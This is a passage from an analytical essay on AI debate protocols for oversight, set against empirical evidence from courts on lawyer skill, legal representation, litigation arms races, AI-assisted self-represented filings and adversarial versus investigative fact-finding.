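| Feature debate | Knowledge of every relevant fact | Has accurate prior beliefs and time for every relevant fact |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Enough power to write or check the full argument | Gives answers whose frequencies the debaters can predict |
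| Prover-estimator debate | For Alice, a stable argument and the answer to each sub-claim; for Bob, more power than Alice | Is right about the simplest claims |
| Debate with random sampling | For Alice, the same; for Bob, an understanding of how her argument fits together | Is right about the simplest claims |
| Debate with few queries | Unlimited power | Follows a rule that the debaters can simulate |

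The protocols that rely on human opinion take it as the truth at the last step. If people share a mistaken belief about a simple claim, the debater who agrees with them wins, however evenly the protocol matches the two sides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 whether debate could still work when people give wrong answers to some questions, but left the question open.

None of the theorems shows that training will produce the debaters it describes. A trained model may learn a strategy that beats its usual opponent but isn't the best available, and it may predict human judgements badly. Nobody has shown how often practical questions have stable arguments.

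These protocols may also be unable to use some knowledge gained from experience. Barnes and Christiano point out that long experience often justifies experts' confidence in an answer even when they can't write down an argument that a layperson could check. A model that has learned from millions of examples may be in the same position. It would then lose under these rules even when it was right and its opponent was no stronger.

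## Whether the stronger lawyer wins: evidence from courts

Designers of debate protocols try to limit a stronger debater's advantage. Courts have few such safeguards, so their records can show how large a stronger lawyer's advantage is without them. If it were negligible, there would be little point in making lawyers equally capable.

Win rates alone don't show how much a lawyer's skill affects the outcome, because clients and lawyers choose each other. Suppose a strong case wins 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, whoever argues it. If three-quarters of a famous lawyer's cases are strong and only a quarter of an obscure lawyer's are, the famous lawyer wins 60% of the time and the obscure one 40%, even though they are equally skilled. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) points out that win rates can also understate the skill of good lawyers, if they attract harder cases.

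Settlements distort the record further and can make the better lawyer look worse, because the result of a civil case is usually public only if it reaches trial, and most cases don't. Suppose a good lawyer has 60 strong cases and 40 weak ones, and her opponents settle all the strong ones on generous terms. She tries the 40 weak cases and wins 12, or 30%. A less able lawyer with the same 100 cases, whose opponents see no need to settle, tries them all and wins 54%.

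Researchers avoid both problems when they find a court that hands out lawyers by rota or by lot.

### Defendants who did not choose their lawyers

In April 1993, Philadelphia began assigning every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the outcomes for 3,157 people charged between 1994 and 2005. The public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs and had their own investigators. Appointed lawyers received a flat fee of $2,000 to prepare a case for trial.

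Anderson and Heaton estimate that having a public defender lowered a defendant's chance of a murder conviction by 19%, from 56.5% to about 45.5%. It lowered the chance of a life sentence by 62%, from about 26% to 10%, and expected time in prison by 24%. On the Elo scale, the drop in murder convictions equals about 77 points and the drop in life sentences about 200. Yet about 80% of defendants in both groups were convicted of some charge. Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty much more often, so many may have accepted a lesser charge while other defendants went to trial for murder and lost.

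Many defendants changed lawyers, which complicates the estimates. Only 59% of those assigned a public defender had one at arraignment, as did 15.5% of the others. People who switch may differ from people who don't, so Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as the court first assigned them. The share receiving life sentences differed by 6.7 points (26.2% versus 19.5%). This gap understates the effect, because the assignment changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants. Dividing by 0.44 gives about 15 points, and adjusting for small differences between the groups gives 16. The effect on murder convictions is less certain, because without the adjustments it is only five points, which could be chance.

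Lawyers in the same office also differ. The public defender's office in Las Vegas assigns felony cases to its lawyers at random. In *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment*, Abrams and Yoon (2008) followed 76 of these lawyers through 11,866 cases. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than clients of one at the 10th. Lawyers with ten years' experience obtained sentences 17% shorter than first-year lawyers did, but a lawyer's law school made no measurable difference. The lawyer's identity explained as much additional variation in sentence length as all the recorded facts about the case and the defendant had explained.

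The effects are smaller where both kinds of lawyer have good support. When several people are accused over the same incident in San Francisco, the public defender's office tries to represent only one, and the others get private lawyers. Guidelines there call for similar pay for both kinds of lawyer. In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov (2022) compared 7,164 co-defendants in such cases. Those with a public defender were 6.4% less likely to be convicted and 22% less likely to go to prison, and their expected prison terms were 10% shorter.

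A public defender had about an hour to read the papers and pick a client, so the assignment was not random. The head of the office told Shem-Tov that his lawyers took whoever was in the most trouble, while the bar association suspected them of taking the easier cases. Shem-Tov found no sign of either pattern in the defendants' charges, criminal histories or backgrounds. The comparison may understate the effect, because a public defender who gets evidence excluded can help every defendant in the case.

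Ordinary comparisons are biased in opposite directions in these two cities, which shows how hard the direction is to guess. In San Francisco, a direct comparison of all defendants makes public defenders look better than they are, with prison terms 33% shorter instead of 10%. In Philadelphia, the usual statistical adjustments make public defenders look worse than they are, showing no effect on murder convictions and less than a third of the actual effect on life sentences.

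The newest study, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh's *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (2026), examined 20,895 minor criminal charges that a rota had distributed among 180 private lawyers in the county that includes Austin, Texas. It rated each lawyer by how often their charges were dismissed in other months, after allowing for the type of charge and defendant. Having a lawyer at the 90th percentile rather than the 10th raised the chance of dismissal, which averaged 53%, by six percentage points. The better lawyers had less experience on average and were less likely to have attended a top law school, but these characteristics and race together explained only 8% of the variation in quality.

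More experienced lawyers got better results in Las Vegas but worse results in Austin, so a court could not get equal advocates by matching their CVs.

In all four studies, the defence changed and the prosecution stayed the same. They show that changing the capability gap changes outcomes, but not which lawyers came closest to matching their opponents. Anderson and Heaton list an earlier study, from 2010, in which Jennifer Bennett Shinall found that the prosecutor's skill made more difference than the defence lawyer's. If that holds widely, improving the defence alone may leave much of the gap in place.

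### Tenants who get a lawyer

Housing courts come closer to a direct test of parity, because one side usually has a lawyer and the other does not. In New York in the early 1990s, one survey found that 98% of landlords and 12% of tenants had lawyers. Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, recruited 268 poor tenants queuing at the Manhattan court and randomly offered half of them a free lawyer. Courts entered judgments against 32% of tenants who received the offer and 52% of those who did not.

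The effect of *having* a lawyer should be larger than the 20-point gap, because only 56% of the tenants offered a lawyer got one. Staff had planned to give some tenants only advice or a paralegal's help, and the service remained uneven after they dropped that plan. In the other group, 4% found lawyers on their own. The offer therefore changed representation for about 52% of tenants, and dividing the 20-point gap by 0.52 suggests that a lawyer lowered the chance of losing by about 38 points. That may be too high, since some tenants without a lawyer still got advice. Seron and colleagues' headline figures are that 22% of tenants with lawyers lost, compared with 51% of those without. Their group sizes suggest that these figures compare the two kinds of tenant directly, which reintroduces some of the selection bias that the lottery had removed.

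Some of the benefit had little to do with skilled argument. About 28% of tenants who were not offered a lawyer failed to appear or defaulted, compared with 16% of those who were. The volunteers were mostly corporate lawyers who knew little about housing law and relied on guidance from legal aid staff. Having any lawyer may therefore matter more than having one as good as the landlord's.

A trial in Massachusetts had a very different result. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied people appealing decisions about unemployment benefits. A respected Harvard student clinic offered to represent some of them, chosen at random. The offer had no statistically significant effect on who won, but it delayed the decision by about two weeks.

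Even if using a lawyer raised the chance of winning by 20 points, the trial could easily have missed the effect. About 39% of the people who received no offer probably found help elsewhere. If 95% of those with an offer used a lawyer, the two groups' win rates would differ by only 11 points. The trial covered 207 cases, according to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomized trials. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error could be as wide as 14 points either way.

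Greiner and Pattanayak defend measuring the effect of offering representation, because a legal aid office controls its offers and researchers can ethically randomize only the offers. They also suggest why even excellent lawyers might change little. The people who contacted the clinic may have been unusually capable, the issues may have been simple, or the judges may have been good at helping people without lawyers.

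Greiner and Pattanayak then ran two eviction trials with Jonathan Hennessy in the same state, with different results. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013) found that in a district court, about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who received only limited help. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012) found no statistically significant benefit in a housing court from offering full representation instead of a lawyer for the day.

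Slides by Greiner and colleagues compare the two settings. Staff in the district court programme sought out tenants early and screened their cases, and the lawyers were aggressive. The housing court sent people on the day of their hearing to a specialist, who told them forcefully how their case was likely to end and also investigated the facts. This fits Parisi, Luppi and Guerra's model, in which the parties' efforts affect the outcome less when an official investigates. But the outreach and the lawyers' style also differed, so it is unclear from the trials which difference mattered.

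New York later offered free lawyers to poor tenants across the city. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, by Cassidy and Currie, finds that tenants who gained lawyers faced fewer eviction warrants and smaller judgments. Landlords may respond to a programme of that size. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, by Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), estimates that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years. A trial with 268 tenants could not have detected this rent increase, because it falls on people who never go to court.

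### Parties who keep coming back

A landlord who files hundreds of eviction cases has advantages that a lawyer cannot give a tenant. In a 1974 article, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the legal scholar Marc Galanter called such parties "repeat players" and contrasted them with "one-shotters", who seldom go to court. A repeat player writes the lease with future disputes in mind, knows the court's staff and can spread the cost of a specialist over many cases. It can also accept losing some of them. It settles cases that might set a bad precedent and saves its money for those that might set a good one, so over the years the rules shift in its favour.

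Galanter thought better lawyers for one-shotters would narrow this gap but not close it. Two parties with equally good lawyers can therefore still be unequal if one of them prepared for the dispute before it began.

Political scientists and sociologists have tested his argument on appeals. Appeal courts usually uphold the decision below, so a simple count of wins would favour whoever won there. In a 1987 study of 16 state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970, Stanton Wheeler and colleagues instead compared how often each type of party won its own appeals with how often its opponents won theirs. For example, if businesses win 45% of their appeals against individuals, and individuals win 40% of theirs against businesses, businesses have a net advantage of five points. The study found that stronger parties had an average net advantage of about five points over weaker ones. Donald Songer and Reginald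 Sheehan (1992) found larger differences in the federal courts of appeals, where the national government did especially well.

The government may win partly because it chooses well which cases to appeal, and comparing matched with mismatched parties does not remove this problem. The comparison can reveal the effect of inequality, but it cannot show whether equal parties lead the court to the truth. When two businesses face each other, the net advantage of businesses is zero by definition, whether or not the right one wins.

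### Corrected errors and new ones

Nearly all the evidence from courts has the same limitation. Random assignment shows that a different lawyer would have changed some verdicts, but not whether the changed verdicts would have been more accurate. In Philadelphia, 11 more defendants in every hundred avoided a murder conviction when they had a public defender. The effect on accuracy could be anything from a rise of 11 percentage points, if all 11 were innocent of murder, to a fall of 11, if all were guilty.

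If a court would convict a defendant with one lawyer and acquit the same defendant with another, one of those verdicts must be wrong. The error rates under the two kinds of lawyer must therefore add up to at least 11 percentage points, an average of at least 5.5%. The true figure could be much higher, because this method cannot detect cases that the court would get wrong with either lawyer.

We can learn even less about the truth advantage from win rates. In the contest where merit multiplies effort, suppose one side is four times as efficient as the other and is right half the time. The stronger side wins 80% of cases if the truth makes no difference, and 75% if being right triples the weight of a side's effort. Those figures would be hard to tell apart in court records, yet with equal advocates the judge would be right half the time in the first scenario and three-quarters of the time in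 the second.

Legal aid staff told Seron and colleagues that they worked out how much rent tenants owed, claimed reductions for repairs that landlords had neglected, and dealt with welfare payments that had gone to the wrong landlord. If so, at least some judgments against tenants without lawyers were mistakes. But these lawyers were describing their own work, and nobody checked how often they also helped tenants avoid paying debts they owed.

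Mikdash and colleagues sorted charges by how hard they are to prove. The best tenth of lawyers helped Black defendants more than white ones, mainly on harder charges, such as those that depend on what the defendant intended. On these charges, the extra benefit was 15 percentage points more dismissals. On charges with clearer evidence, such as driving without a valid licence, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that skill matters more where the evidence leaves room for argument, although the figures measure the difference between two groups of defendants, not the lawyers' overall effect.

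Exonerations come closer to showing whether a defendant was actually guilty. Anderson and Heaton cite a 2005 study by Talia Roitberg Harmon and William Lofquist, who compared prisoners whom courts had cleared after a death sentence with executed prisoners they believed to be innocent. They found evidence that the lawyers' skill affected who survived. A better defence can therefore prevent the execution of an innocent person. But a lawyer who got everyone acquitted would look perfect in such a study, so measuring accuracy requires guilty defendants as well as innocent ones. Mock trials can include both, because the experimenter decides in advance what happened.

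Later reversals are a weaker substitute, because calling the first decision wrong assumes that the appeal judge was right, and the appeal judge is the person the lawyers were trying to persuade. About a third of the Harvard clinic's clients had been refused benefits by officials and would eventually win on appeal. If those refusals were wrong, the two-week delay probably made these clients wait longer for money they were owed.

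Independent reviewers can judge the merits of a case without hearing the lawyers. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), David Studdert and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims and decide whether a medical error had caused an injury. Patients received money in 73% of the claims where the reviewers found that an error had caused an injury, and received nothing in 72% of those where they found no error. If the two sides were equally capable, this would suggest that equal advocates lead to the right outcome a little under three times as often as the wrong one. But the study did not measure how capable they were, most of the claims were settled rather than decided in court, and the reviewers sometimes found it hard to decide whether there had been an error.

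## Whether spending rises when both sides are well equipped

A lawyer often improves a client's chances, so each side has an incentive to hire one even if two lawyers would cancel each other out. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) measured how strong this incentive is and what happened when both sides hired lawyers.

### Four combinations of lawyers

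Suppose a union and an employer take a dispute over next year's pay rise to an arbitrator. A lawyer costs $x$. If only one side has a lawyer, the expected award moves in that side's favour by $a$, and if both do, the two effects cancel out. The table shows what each side gains or loses compared with a hearing without lawyers.

| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has no lawyer | Employer $0$, union $0$ | Employer $-a$, union $a-x$ |
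| Employer has a lawyer | Employer $a-x$, union $-a$ | Employer $-x$, union $-x$ |

Suppose that $a$ is $50,000 and $x$ is $10,000. If the employer has no lawyer, the union gains $40,000 by hiring one. If the employer has a lawyer, the union loses $10,000 by hiring one too and $50,000 by going without. The union should therefore hire a lawyer in either case, and so should the employer. Each then pays $10,000 for the same award they would have received if neither had hired a lawyer. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever $a$ is larger than $x$.

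In Tullock's contest each side chooses how much to spend, whereas here each chooses only whether to hire a lawyer, which researchers can observe much more easily than the amount spent.

### Police and fire pay in New Jersey

From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey's default method for settling pay disputes between towns and their police officers and firefighters was final-offer arbitration. Each side proposed a percentage rise, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. Ashenfelter and colleagues collected 814 of these cases. When neither side had a lawyer, the employer won 41% of the time. The employer won 71% of the time when only the employer had one, 19% when only the union did, and 45% when both did.

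After allowing for the year and for how generous the offers were, a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. If the two offers were two percentage points apart, which was fairly typical, that increase was worth half a percent of pay. Ashenfelter and colleagues value a permanent 1% rise at $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so half a percent was worth at least $1,000. Unions typically paid their lawyers about $5,000 and employers paid up to $15,000. Hiring a lawyer was therefore worth the fee for a union with five officers and an employer with 15, and most police forces are larger than that.

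Ashenfelter and colleagues cannot rule out that lawyers turned down weak cases, which would make lawyers look more effective than they were. They expect this bias to matter less in pay disputes than in disputes about past events, because a lawyer can strengthen a weak pay case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer.

Over the years, the parties increasingly behaved as the payoff table predicts. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% from 1990 to 1995. By the end, each side used a lawyer about 90% of the time. Most of the increase came from employers, who had started far behind the unions. In years when employers closed the gap by ten percentage points, their win rate was about five points higher.

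A town and its police union meet again at every new contract, so in theory each could have gone without a lawyer as long as the other did too, saving both fees. Few seem to have done so, and employers with more experience of arbitration were, if anything, more likely to hire a lawyer.

### What the matching win rates show

Ashenfelter and colleagues conclude that agreeing not to hire lawyers would have been cheaper and apparently would not have changed the outcomes, since employers won about as often when both sides had lawyers (45%) as when neither did (41%). But only 61 cases had no lawyers, so the true effect of lawyers on both sides could be anywhere from a nine-point drop in employers' win rate to a 17-point rise.

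Lawyers could change accuracy even if win rates stayed the same. Suppose the employer's offer is the more reasonable one in 40 disputes out of 100. Without lawyers, arbitrators choose it in 25 of those 40 and in 15 of the other 60. With two lawyers, they choose it in 35 of the 40 and in 5 of the other 60. Employers win 40 cases either way, but accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. Ashenfelter and colleagues think two lawyers probably make awards less variable, even if the average stays the same.

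The New Jersey data therefore support the sceptics about cost but leave accuracy open. The contest model in which merit multiplies effort also predicts that two equal advocates get the same result whether they spend a lot or a little, and it gives the truth an advantage.

Lawyers also seem to have helped at first by correcting their clients' expectations. Disputes reach arbitration partly because each side expects to win, and a lawyer who knows what arbitrators usually award can tell a client what to expect. This benefit remains when the other side hires a lawyer too. Between 1978 and 1983, the two sides' offers were about 0.6 percentage points closer together when the employer had a lawyer, at a time when the average gap was two to three points. The effect then disappeared, perhaps because employers had learned what arbitrators would accept. Union lawyers had no measurable effect on the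 gap in any period. The data may understate the benefit, since disputes that lawyers settled never reached an arbitrator.

### Dismissals, small claims and custody

Ashenfelter and colleagues found the same pattern in data that other researchers had collected on three more kinds of dispute.

| Dispute and measure | Neither has a lawyer | Only this side has one | Only the other side has one | Both have lawyers |
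|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey pay: employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissed workers: union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Pittsburgh court claims: share of claim the plaintiff receives | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| California custody: mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In every row, the result when both sides have lawyers lies between the results when only one side does. The dismissal study covered 755 arbitrations, and many of the arbitrators decided several cases, so it could compare cases before the same arbitrator. This comparison showed that lawyers did more than help clients pick a sympathetic arbitrator.

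Going by the Pittsburgh figures, a plaintiff whose lawyer takes a third of the award keeps about 55% of the claim against an unrepresented defendant, compared with 60% without a lawyer. Against a defendant who has a lawyer, the plaintiff keeps 43% with a lawyer and 24% without one. Plaintiffs therefore had little reason to hire a lawyer first but a strong reason to hire one if the defendant did. Defendants had a strong reason to hire first, because a lawyer could cut what they owed from 60% of the claim to 24%.

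The custody figures are the weakest evidence because the fathers who hired lawyers may have been the ones who wanted custody, while nearly all the mothers wanted it.

### Making the other side pay

Lawyers can also raise the opponent's costs directly, which neither the payoff table nor Tullock's formula includes. In American lawsuits this happens mainly through discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other before trial. The side that receives the demand must pay to search its records and decide which documents are relevant and which it may withhold. It can retaliate by hiding the useful pages among thousands of useless ones.

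*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reviews the history of discovery. The drafters of the discovery rules expected lawyers to share information cooperatively so that cases would settle. But Judge Frank Easterbrook compared discovery to nuclear war in a well-known article, and the law professor Charles Yablon described a party that printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper so that the other side's lawyers would struggle to read them.

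Such tactics can be profitable even if they never affect a verdict. Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant both expect a court to award $50,000, and a trial would cost each of them $25,000. The plaintiff would accept anything above $25,000 and the defendant would pay anything below $75,000, so if they split the difference they settle at $50,000. If the plaintiff then cuts its own costs to $10,000 and raises the defendant's to $40,000, the range becomes $40,000 to $90,000 and they settle at $65,000, even though the merits of the case are the same. When both sides' costs are equal, the settlement stays at the expected award however high those costs are, so parity has a benefit apart from any effect on the judge.

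Discovery accounts for roughly a third to a half of the cost of litigation in cases that involve it. Digital records could have reduced that cost, since software can search a million emails faster than a team of lawyers can search a warehouse. But companies also began to keep far more documents, which gave opponents more to ask for. A trade association of civil defence lawyers, whose members often complain about discovery, estimated that parties produced more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

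Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence is too limited to show that digitization caused the increase, but it does show that better tools did not prevent one. They also cite a 2017 survey in which a patent case worth less than $1 million typically cost $500,000 a side. Together, the two sides spent more than the case was worth, whereas two equal sides in Tullock's contest spend a combined total of only half the prize. One reason may be that a patent owner also gains from deterring other companies. These figures all come from large companies and expensive disputes, so they reveal little about ordinary lawsuits.

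### AI for both sides

Curl and colleagues expect AI to repeat this history. They distinguish a lawyer's outputs, such as briefs and motions, from the outcomes clients want, such as winning or settling. AI makes outputs cheaper, but if a case depends on whose lawyer does better work, and both lawyers have AI, winning takes more and better work than before. Lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to resist the extra work. This is close to Tullock's contest, where cheaper argument leaves spending unchanged and gives the judge more to read.

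Curl and colleagues accept that some of the extra work may help courts reach the right answer, but doubt that this is worth the burden on judges. They also see signs of a race in contracts, where merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. But they cite the legal scholar John Coates, who argues that the added pages deal with real new risks.

Abramowicz (2025) is more hopeful in *Law's Cost Disease*, though he calls his forecast highly uncertain. He argues that high legal costs make settlement resemble a game of chicken, in which the merits matter less. A defendant who would have to spend $20,000 to defeat a baseless claim might pay $15,000 to settle it. If AI cut the cost of defence to $2,000, the claim would be worth less than $2,000 to the person threatening it. More cases would then go to trial, and settlements would depend more on who was right.

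The disagreement is about whether making each page cheaper also makes the whole case cheaper. If the parties spend every saving on more pages, the baseless claim is still worth $15,000. Abramowicz's prediction is more plausible where a case has a natural end, such as a dispute over a single debt that the defendant can prove she has already paid. Curl and colleagues' prediction is more plausible where there is always another document to request.

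### People who have no lawyer now

The arms-race argument depends on both sides already having lawyers, but often one side has none. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants in American debt-collection lawsuits lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit and responding is not complicated. AI would give these people a defence where they now have none.

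Bibas, a federal judge, makes this case in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025). He argues that adversarial procedure assumes each side has a competent, well-funded lawyer, and that decades of calls for free legal help have not achieved this. He thinks AI is probably already better than people who represent themselves, and that they should therefore compare it with having no help rather than with having a good lawyer.

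In New Jersey, employers facing a union's lawyer won 19% of cases without a lawyer of their own and 45% with one. In Pittsburgh, plaintiffs facing a defendant's lawyer received 24% of what they claimed without a lawyer and 65% with one. An AI as good as a lawyer could produce changes of that size for a side that had no lawyer, before equally equipped sides began trying to outspend each other. But making unequal sides equal also raises spending in Tullock's contest, so AI can reduce inequality and start an arms race at the same time.

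### What has happened in federal courts

So far, AI seems to have helped people get into court more than it has helped them win. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%, and the number of such cases reached 41,490, almost double the earlier average. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 up to May. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about the same. Cases without lawyers grew mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task at the start is to write a clear account of what happened, and hardly at all in patent and securities law.

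Nearly all the new cases came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose cases rose from about 19,700 a year to 39,167, while self-represented defendants' cases fell slightly. These numbers don't show whether defendants are defending themselves better, since people cannot choose to be sued. Most debt and eviction cases are in state courts, where AI could be having a different effect.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used features of the writing to identify complaints that AI had probably drafted, and compared them with other complaints from people without lawyers. The AI-style complaints cited far more legal authorities. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win.

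If AI lets people sue who would otherwise have given up, and their claims are weaker on average, the dismissal rate rises even if every one of them is better off with AI. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes one such litigant, Zhong, who has no legal training and speaks English as a second language. He calls AI "a game changer" and has had some early success. Still, the complaints look more professional without doing better in court, which is the gap between outputs and outcomes that Curl and colleagues describe.

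It is also uncertain how much of the growth AI caused. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls such software a suspect research method and objects to treating people without lawyers as a burden. Cohen-Sasson attributes about 14% of recent freely written complaints to AI. By his count of all federal civil cases, self-represented plaintiffs now file 55% more per quarter than before ChatGPT, so about 35% of their current filings are additional. Because 35% is well above 14%, either many people use AI in ways that leave no trace in the text, or something else is also leading more of them to file.

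The burden on courts is easier to see. In the second quarter of 2025, the average court recorded 158% more filings, orders and other entries in the first six months of self-represented cases than before AI. If judges and their staff spent no more time on these cases, each entry would get about 39% as much time as before. This could make rulings less accurate even if every argument were as good as before.

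Nobody has yet measured how much more the other side spends in response. Katz's model predicts that the favourite works harder when the underdog becomes stronger. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, describes AI-assisted plaintiffs as a costly new opponent for large law firms. Strom also reports one firm's finding that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose 49% in a year.

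### Limits on filings

Courts have begun to object to excessive AI filings. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court gave litigants the warning quoted in the title in October 2026. The next month, a Florida appeal court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing any more documents of his own in his case after he had allegedly "flooded" the trial court with them, according to *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026). *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) describes three other Florida judges who criticized a practising family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

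An order against one person doesn't affect anyone else's access to the court. A general limit on who may file, or a ban on AI, would most hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer. A ban is also hard to enforce, because a judge cannot see who drafted a document at home. A federal judge in Ohio imposed such a ban in 2023, forbidding both lawyers and self-represented parties to use AI in preparing any filing.

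Page limits treat both sides alike and protect the judge's time, but they do less to limit spending, because a party can still pay for 50 drafts of the same ten pages and submit the best. The federal rule that discovery must be proportional to the needs of the case may also fail to limit spending, because a judge may reasonably allow the parties to request more documents as each one becomes cheaper to produce. Curl and colleagues suggest that judges could instead appoint neutral experts, whom both parties pay, or officials who supervise discovery.

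The parties can also agree not to use lawyers. Some union contracts provide for "expedited arbitration", which usually bans lawyers and prevents the decision from setting a precedent. A decision that affects only one case is less worth fighting over, so the parties have less reason to want lawyers. Some small-claims courts ban lawyers too. Bibas cites a Californian county where a single small-claims courtroom handled about 5,000 cases a year and usually brought them to trial within two months.

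### Why making the loser pay can raise spending

Many countries make the losing side pay some or all of the winner's legal costs. One might expect this to discourage waste, but in Tullock's contest it does the opposite. Suppose that the two sides spend $x$ and $y$, and that the loser must reimburse a share $s$ of the winner's costs. The first side receives $sx$ if it wins and pays $sy$ if it loses. On average this comes to

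$$\frac{x}{x+y}\,sx - \frac{y}{x+y}\,sy = s(x-y)$$

so its expected profit is

$$\frac{x}{x+y}V - (1-s)x - sy$$

Each dollar the first side spends now costs it only $1-s$ dollars on average, because spending more also makes it more likely that the opponent will foot the bill. Two equal sides each spend

$$\frac{V}{4(1-s)}$$

In a $100,000 case, each side spends $25,000 if the loser repays nothing and $50,000 if the loser repays half of the winner's costs. If the loser repays everything, a side's expected bill equals whatever its opponent spends. Spending more doesn't raise that bill, so a side is limited only by how much money it has. Courts that use such rules usually let the winner recover only reasonable costs, which keeps the share repaid, $s$, below 1 and discourages the most extravagant spending.

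Making the loser pay also changes which cases people bring. Suppose each side would spend $8,000. A plaintiff with a 10% chance of winning $100,000 expects to gain $2,000 by suing if each side pays its own costs, but to lose $4,400 if the loser pays for both. A plaintiff with a 90% chance of winning $5,000 expects to lose $3,500 if each side pays its own costs, but to gain $2,900 if the loser pays for both. The loser-pays rule thus discourages weak claims and encourages strong claims for small sums, but raises spending in the cases that go ahead.

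The rule would do less to restrain people who represent themselves with AI. A plaintiff who has spent almost nothing has almost no legal costs to recover after winning, and one with no savings has little money to lose. The rule would most affect people with modest savings, who might drop a good claim because they could not risk having to pay the other side's lawyers.

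## Whether advocates find the truth better than an investigating judge

A court could avoid much of this spending by letting the judge investigate, as Tullock recommended. Rival lawyers are then worth paying for only if they bring her closer to the truth than she would get alone. Field studies of lawyers cannot show whether they do, because nobody knows which verdicts were right. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the right answer, or at least the true balance of the evidence, before anyone argues.

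### Searching harder when the evidence is bad

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested the claim that partisan lawyers find more facts than neutral ones. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend in a fight, perhaps in self-defence. The students had five chances to buy facts, which became more expensive as they bought more, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Partisan students represented one of the two men and earned more if he won. Neutral students were told to help the judge decide fairly and accurately, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

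Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the evidence was against them. In that case they bought about 26 facts each, while neutral students who found the same mix bought about 20. When at least half of the facts favoured the partisans, the two groups did not reliably differ. The neutral students' diligence is surprising because they spent points on every fact and gained nothing from the verdict. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that an investigator needs a reward to search at all, though people may behave differently in a short experiment than over a career.

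Partisans also withheld nearly all the unfavourable facts they found. When partisans opposed each other and the facts were split 25–75, the judge received a split of about 36–64, so the weak case looked stronger than it was. The students' purchases explain most of this. The student with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 were favourable to that case. The opponent bought only 17, of which about 13 were favourable to the other side. Of these 20 or so favourable facts, 35% supported the weak case.

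If both students had bought the same amount of evidence, their selective reporting would have cancelled out, as it does in Froeb and Kobayashi's coin-flipping model. But the student who was losing bought 60% more. For a judge who decides in proportion to the evidence, this extra searching cuts the truth advantage from about 191 Elo points to 100.

Pairs of neutral students passed on the 25–75 split almost unchanged. Lind and colleagues nevertheless see some value in the partisans' distortion, because the first facts that lawyers find may be unrepresentative by chance, and the losing side's extra searching guards against that. But if those facts were representative, the extra searching makes the stronger side's case look weaker than it should. The students' judge never gave a verdict, so the experiment does not show how often this would change the outcome. A judge who sides with whoever has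 more than half the evidence would decide the same way at 64% as at 75%, but one who requires 70% would not.

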